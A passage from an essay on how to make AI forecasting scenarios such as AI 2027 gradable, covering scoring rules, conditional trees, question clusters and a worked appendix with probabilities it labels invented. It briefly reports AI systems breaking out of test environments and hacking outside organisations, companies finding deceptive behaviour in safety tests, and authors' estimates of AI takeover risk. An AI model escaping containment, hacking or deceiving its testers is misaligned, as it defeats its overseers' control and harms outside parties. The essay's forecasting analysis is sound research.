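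The change is evidence both for and against scenario scrutiny. Kokotajlo and his coauthors spent most of a year writing the story without fixing this weakness, which suggests that writing it was not enough. But the story was specific enough for readers to see the order of events and object to it. Kokotajlo said the main feedback that persuaded him was about the lack of domestic regulation.

Plan A may cause the most regret if the deal works for several years and then collapses. By then there could be 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so 100 times would make it nine or ten times as fast. A race to superintelligence that would have taken a year could then take little more than a month. The plan therefore includes switches that let either country destroy the new data centres. If the switches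 fail, signing the deal could be worse than never having tried.

The authors also disagree about how dangerous the alternatives to Plan A are. Hamamoto reports their estimates for a plan in which the leading company uses a few months of its lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo and Larsen put the risk of a takeover under that plan at about 70 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt, another author, puts it at about 20 percent. The authors' individual estimates for Plan A imply a risk of 19 to 30 percent. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Plan A would greatly reduce the risk by Kokotajlo's estimate but hardly change it by Greenblatt's. Greenblatt could still prefer Plan A for other reasons, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

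Timing is also uncertain. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished the authors had described how the ideal plan would change with the observed rate of progress. The authors varied the date between their two big scenarios, with research automated in 2027 in one and 2030 in the other, but recommended a full plan for only one. An analyst using robust decision making would test Plan A and its alternatives under many combinations of speed, difficulty of alignment, and length of the deal, and report where Plan A stops being the best choice.

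It will be hard to tell whether *AI 2040* influenced anyone. Soon after it came out, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the government to be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging but didn't say his scenario had caused it. In the same month, AI systems had broken out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations, which would have alarmed the employees anyway.

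The authors can still make the recommendation testable. They could name a few decisions they hope to change, such as whether Congress funds research on verification by the end of 2027, and ask independent forecasters now how likely each is. They could also state what would make them withdraw Plan A, such as a failed trial of the inspection technology or a Chinese refusal to discuss it.

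## Writing a scenario so that it can be graded later

Most problems in grading a scenario arise because the author left out something only the author knew. Graders then have to guess which claims depend on which, what would count as a test, and how late an event can happen and still count, and they have to guess after seeing the results. The author can settle these questions in an appendix without changing the story.

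### What to settle before publishing

The most useful addition is a set of probabilities for the branches the story doesn't follow. Without them, one early failure can leave almost everything after it unscored. Each later step needs at least two probabilities, one if its condition is met and one if it isn't. In the A-B-C scenario, the second probability (0.2) made the government takeover gradable after automation had failed.

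The author should also list the earlier steps that each claim needs and, separately, those that only make it more likely. Otherwise, graders have to infer this from the prose. With the list, graders can avoid counting one mistake several times, and the author can't use a failed step to excuse a claim that never depended on it. *AI 2027* could have stated in one line whether the theft of model weights needed a Chinese national push.

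A single date leads to arguments about whether the author meant the most likely date, the median or a fast case. A range avoids this if it gives the chance that the event will have happened by each of several dates. Suppose an author gives 25 percent by June 2027, 45 percent by December 2027 and 70 percent by December 2028, and the event happens in March 2028. The average Brier score is:

(0.25² + 0.45² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.12

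A rival who wrote only "December 2027" in effect gave probabilities of 0, 1 and 1 for the same three dates, and scores 0.33. The author should also split the remaining 30 percent between "later" and "never", because a late step affects the rest of the story differently from one that never happens.

Each test needs a named data source, or graders can choose whichever measure suits them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to find informative forecasting questions, reproduces a prediction market question about whether Americans will come to see AI as a bigger threat to humanity than climate change. Its entire resolution rule is "Will be decided subjectively unless I see a poll on this".

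Another of their questions, about revenue from deep learning, is graded as a yes if any one of four named market research firms reports the required growth. If each firm had an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly reporting it, at least one would do so 59 percent of the time. Sources can also disappear. RAND has closed its public forecasting platform and left only a read-only archive, so a scenario that runs for years should name a backup for every source.

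The author also has to say how late a step may be before it counts as failed, and whether later steps then keep their dates or move with it. Otherwise, people could keep explaining a miss away as a delay. The grader already uses the date ranges to grade timing, so the tolerance is mainly for deciding when to switch to another branch.

Finally, the author should settle the evaluation plan before events begin. It should include the list of claims, their weights, the scoring rule, the grading dates, the graders' names and a few outside forecasters for comparison. If the *AI 2027* team had published weights in April 2025, for example, there would have been only one way to average its pace figures. Medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure in a trial in advance for the same reason. The author should also store a dated copy of the plan where they can't edit it, and graders should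 grade any later revision separately.

### How many probabilities a full tree needs

Covering every branch quickly becomes impractical. The first yes-or-no step needs one probability, the second needs two (one for each outcome of the first), and the third needs four. Three steps therefore need 7 probabilities, and *n* steps need 2^n − 1. Ten steps need 1,023, which is too many for anyone to estimate carefully.

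Stating the dependencies saves most of this work, because a step needs separate probabilities only for the earlier steps that affect it.

| Steps | Every step depends on all earlier ones | On at most two earlier ones | Only on the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35 | 19 |

The last column is usually wrong for AI, because fast progress would make many steps more likely at once. An author can account for this by making the speed of progress the first step and letting each later step depend on that and on the step before it, which takes 35 probabilities for ten steps.

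Even a few conditional probabilities are hard to get right. McCaslin and colleagues found that skilled forecasters often gave impossible combinations at first. Suppose an author gives automation a 0.6 chance, a treaty a 0.5 chance if automation happens, and a treaty a 0.2 chance overall. The first two numbers imply a 0.3 chance of both automation and a treaty, which can't be higher than the 0.2 chance of a treaty overall. The survey software checked for this and prompted forecasters to revise their answers. An author can run the same check in a spreadsheet.

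The author still has to choose which steps deserve a place in the tree.

### Conditional trees

One way to choose early events is to start from a distant outcome and look for those that would most change its forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would noticeably change it and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A *conditional tree* joins these events in order, with the updated probability of extinction after each one.

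The researchers compared events by their *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects their log score on the distant outcome to improve from learning whether the event happens. An event has a high value of information only if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast a lot.

In the A-B-C scenario, the distant outcome is the treaty, with an overall chance of 0.206 and an expected log score of −0.509. Suppose the author could find out early whether the government takes control. The chance of a treaty would become 0.379 after a takeover, with an expected log score of −0.664, or 0.10 without one, with an expected log score of −0.325. The takeover has a 0.38 chance, so the average is:

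0.38 × (−0.664) + 0.62 × (−0.325) = −0.454

Learning whether the takeover happens gives a gain of 0.509 − 0.454 = 0.055. This is 10.8 percent of the largest possible gain, 0.509, which would come from learning whether the treaty itself happens.

| Early step | Chance of a treaty if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Gain | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coding | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 1.8% |
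| Government takeover | 0.379 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 10.8% |

If the author has room for only one early step, it should be the takeover, even though automation comes first in the story and causes everything that follows.

The interviews produced 75 questions. After a first round at about a minute per question, eight superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 interview questions and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among those due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

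The comparison favours the interview questions because most of them had already passed a round that selected for informativeness, while the researchers chose the others for popularity. One superforecaster's answers also had a large effect. The best-rated question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, housing or the internet. Its average rating was 3.55 percent of the maximum, but this superforecaster's rating was 25 percent and the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. The superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Cases in which the event happens therefore made up half of their original estimate. Without that rating, the average for the 2030 interview questions would be about a third lower.

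The ratings weren't stable either. For questions due by 2030, a superforecaster's ratings in the quick round had almost no correlation (0.03) with those in the longer round two months later. Every superforecaster rated the revenue question worthless in the quick round, yet it came second in the longer one. The quick round was therefore a poor way to choose among the 2030 questions, although the two rounds agreed closely on questions due by 2050.

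More seriously, the measure shows how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what the event would mean. The experts thought extinction would be more likely after AI had shut people out of public life. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that worried participants in another of its studies did expect the risk to fall after a series of deadly AI accidents. A scenario's author should therefore explain why an early step raises or lowers the chance of a later one.

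Filling in a tree may also change the forecast. When seven of the superforecasters later estimated all 16 combinations of four events, their average probability of extinction was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the full group in the main survey. Two of the seven had raised their estimates, one of them from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues thought recent events or the exercise itself could be responsible. Tetlock's experts had similarly inflated their probabilities when they imagined many futures for Canada, so an author should write down the overall probability before filling in the branches.

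### Have any of the questions resolved?

None of the questions that the superforecasters rated has reached its deadline, but one, about deceptive AI, has probably come true already. One of the three ways to get a yes is for a top company to report publicly that its own state-of-the-art system behaved deceptively, and companies now regularly report such behaviour in safety tests. The expert who suggested the question was thinking of a much worse case, in which a system already in use did something harmful or deceptive and an investigation ruled out a mistake. The superforecasters expected a yes to roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk, which a test result would be unlikely to do.

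A question can also resolve as a no even though the development it was meant to track has happened. The earliest question on the full list, due in 2026, came from an expert who suggested watching for AI systems that help to develop AI systems. METR's findings at Anthropic leave little doubt that this has happened. But the finished question is about published review articles, commercial apps and a survey of mechanical engineers, so it could still resolve as a no. Before publishing, an author should reword the test if it could easily resolve as a yes on a trivial result, or as a no despite the development it was meant to track.

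The institute also put its most informative questions online in a public series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Two of them had these forecasts in 2025:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | Metaculus users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shuts many people out of public life | 16% | 37% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | 40% |

The last column is weak evidence. By January 2025, only 16 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* By August 2025, 29 had answered *Will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), also on Metaculus, and its forecast had just moved 21 points in a week. McCaslin and colleagues had worried that complicated questions would attract few forecasters.

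### Question clusters

A conditional tree suits an author with one outcome in mind. For an author with several scenarios, *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposed *question clusters*, which are sets of short-term questions whose answers suggest which scenario is unfolding. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The questions should also be varied, so that one misleading sign doesn't decide the result.

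Scoblic and Tetlock used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which ranged from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For the triumphant one, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. Both answers were no, since Taiwan kept the island and official growth was about 5 percent.

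Those answers provide very little information, because neither event was likely even on the way to a triumphant China. Suppose the chance of such growth was 5 percent if China was heading for triumph and 1 percent if it was heading for stagnation, and the chances for the island were 10 and 5 percent. Two noes change the odds between the scenarios by:

(0.95 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.95) = 0.91

Someone who began with a 50 percent probability on triumph rather than stagnation would end at 48 percent. A growth threshold of 5 percent would have been more useful. If the chance of exceeding it were 70 percent under triumph and 20 percent under stagnation, growth above the threshold would raise the probability of triumph to 78 percent, and a failure to exceed it would lower that probability to 27 percent. Authors often choose dramatic thresholds because they suit the story, and the institute's interviewers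 noticed the same habit in the experts they interviewed.

If forecasters raise the chance of several signs in a cluster at once, a government can react before any of them happens. But a single piece of news could move all those forecasts, so they may provide only as much evidence as one sign.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used a simplified version on its forecasting site, Foretell. CSET's October 2020 brief *Future Indices* linked forecasts of measurable trends to three scenarios for 2025. The scenarios were about the AI industry and technological tensions between the United States and China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). CSET also used the method to narrow experts' disagreement about the Pentagon's future relationship with Silicon Valley.

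These demonstrations don't show that the method works. With 2025 over, someone could check whether the 2020 forecasts pointed to the scenario that came closest. They would also need to compare the cluster with a simpler method, such as asking the same forecasters in 2020 which scenario was most likely. Three scenarios and one outcome would prove little either way, because a random guess would be right a third of the time.

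*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman) describes a newer version that combines the two ways of pruning. Planners write scenarios, break them down into driving forces and observable signals, turn the signals into questions, and keep the questions with the highest value of information. When an answer contradicts an assumption, they revise the scenario. The summary of the method reports no test of whether it improves forecasts or decisions. Revising makes sense for planning, but a grader also needs the original scenario, or the scenario will always seem to have matched events.

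### A rewritten fragment of *AI 2027*

The appendix below turns "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, into a small tree with three steps: the national push, the theft of model weights and the narrow gap with the American leader. *AI 2027* could have included something like it in April 2025. All the probabilities in the tree are invented.

| Step | What counts as a yes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
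| Push | China's government puts the AI research of at least two of five named companies under one state-run project | A government document, or reports by both Reuters and the *Financial Times* |
| Theft | By 31 January 2028, agents of the Chinese state copy the full weights of the best model at one of three named American companies | A public statement by the company or the US government before 2030 |
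| Narrow gap | On 30 June 2028, the best Chinese model at least equals the best American model of three months earlier | Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, or a named panel if the index has closed |

The push has a 15 percent chance of happening by the end of July 2026, 28 percent by the end of the year and 35 percent by the end of February 2027. The February date includes the tolerance for delay. If the push hasn't happened by then, the grader moves to the lower row of the next table.

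| Branch | Chance of a theft | Chance of a narrow gap after a theft | Chance of a narrow gap without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push (0.35) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| No push (0.65) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two tables have everything needed to score all eight paths. The story's own path has a probability of 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 6 percent, so readers can see that the authors don't expect it to happen exactly as written. The overall chance of a theft is about 20 percent, and the overall chance of a narrow gap is about 30 percent.

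Suppose February 2027 ends without a push. That step gets a Brier score of 0.35² = 0.12, but the other two steps can still be graded. The grader scores the theft using the scenario's probability of 0.15, which gives 0.02 if there is no theft and 0.72 if there is one.

Under the evaluation plan, two named graders who did not help write the scenario apply the tests in March 2027, July 2028 and January 2030. They add up the log scores for the three steps and compare the total with the totals of five outside forecasters who filled in the same seven numbers in April 2025. If the authors change a number later, the graders score the new version separately.

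The theft was the hardest step to write because a successful theft might stay secret for years. The test therefore covers only thefts that become public before 2030. If the authors expect half of all thefts to become public in time, a 0.30 chance of a public theft implies a 0.60 chance of any theft. Some futures that the grader marks "no theft" will then include a secret one, which is a reason to set the chance of a narrow gap in that column higher than if nothing had been stolen.
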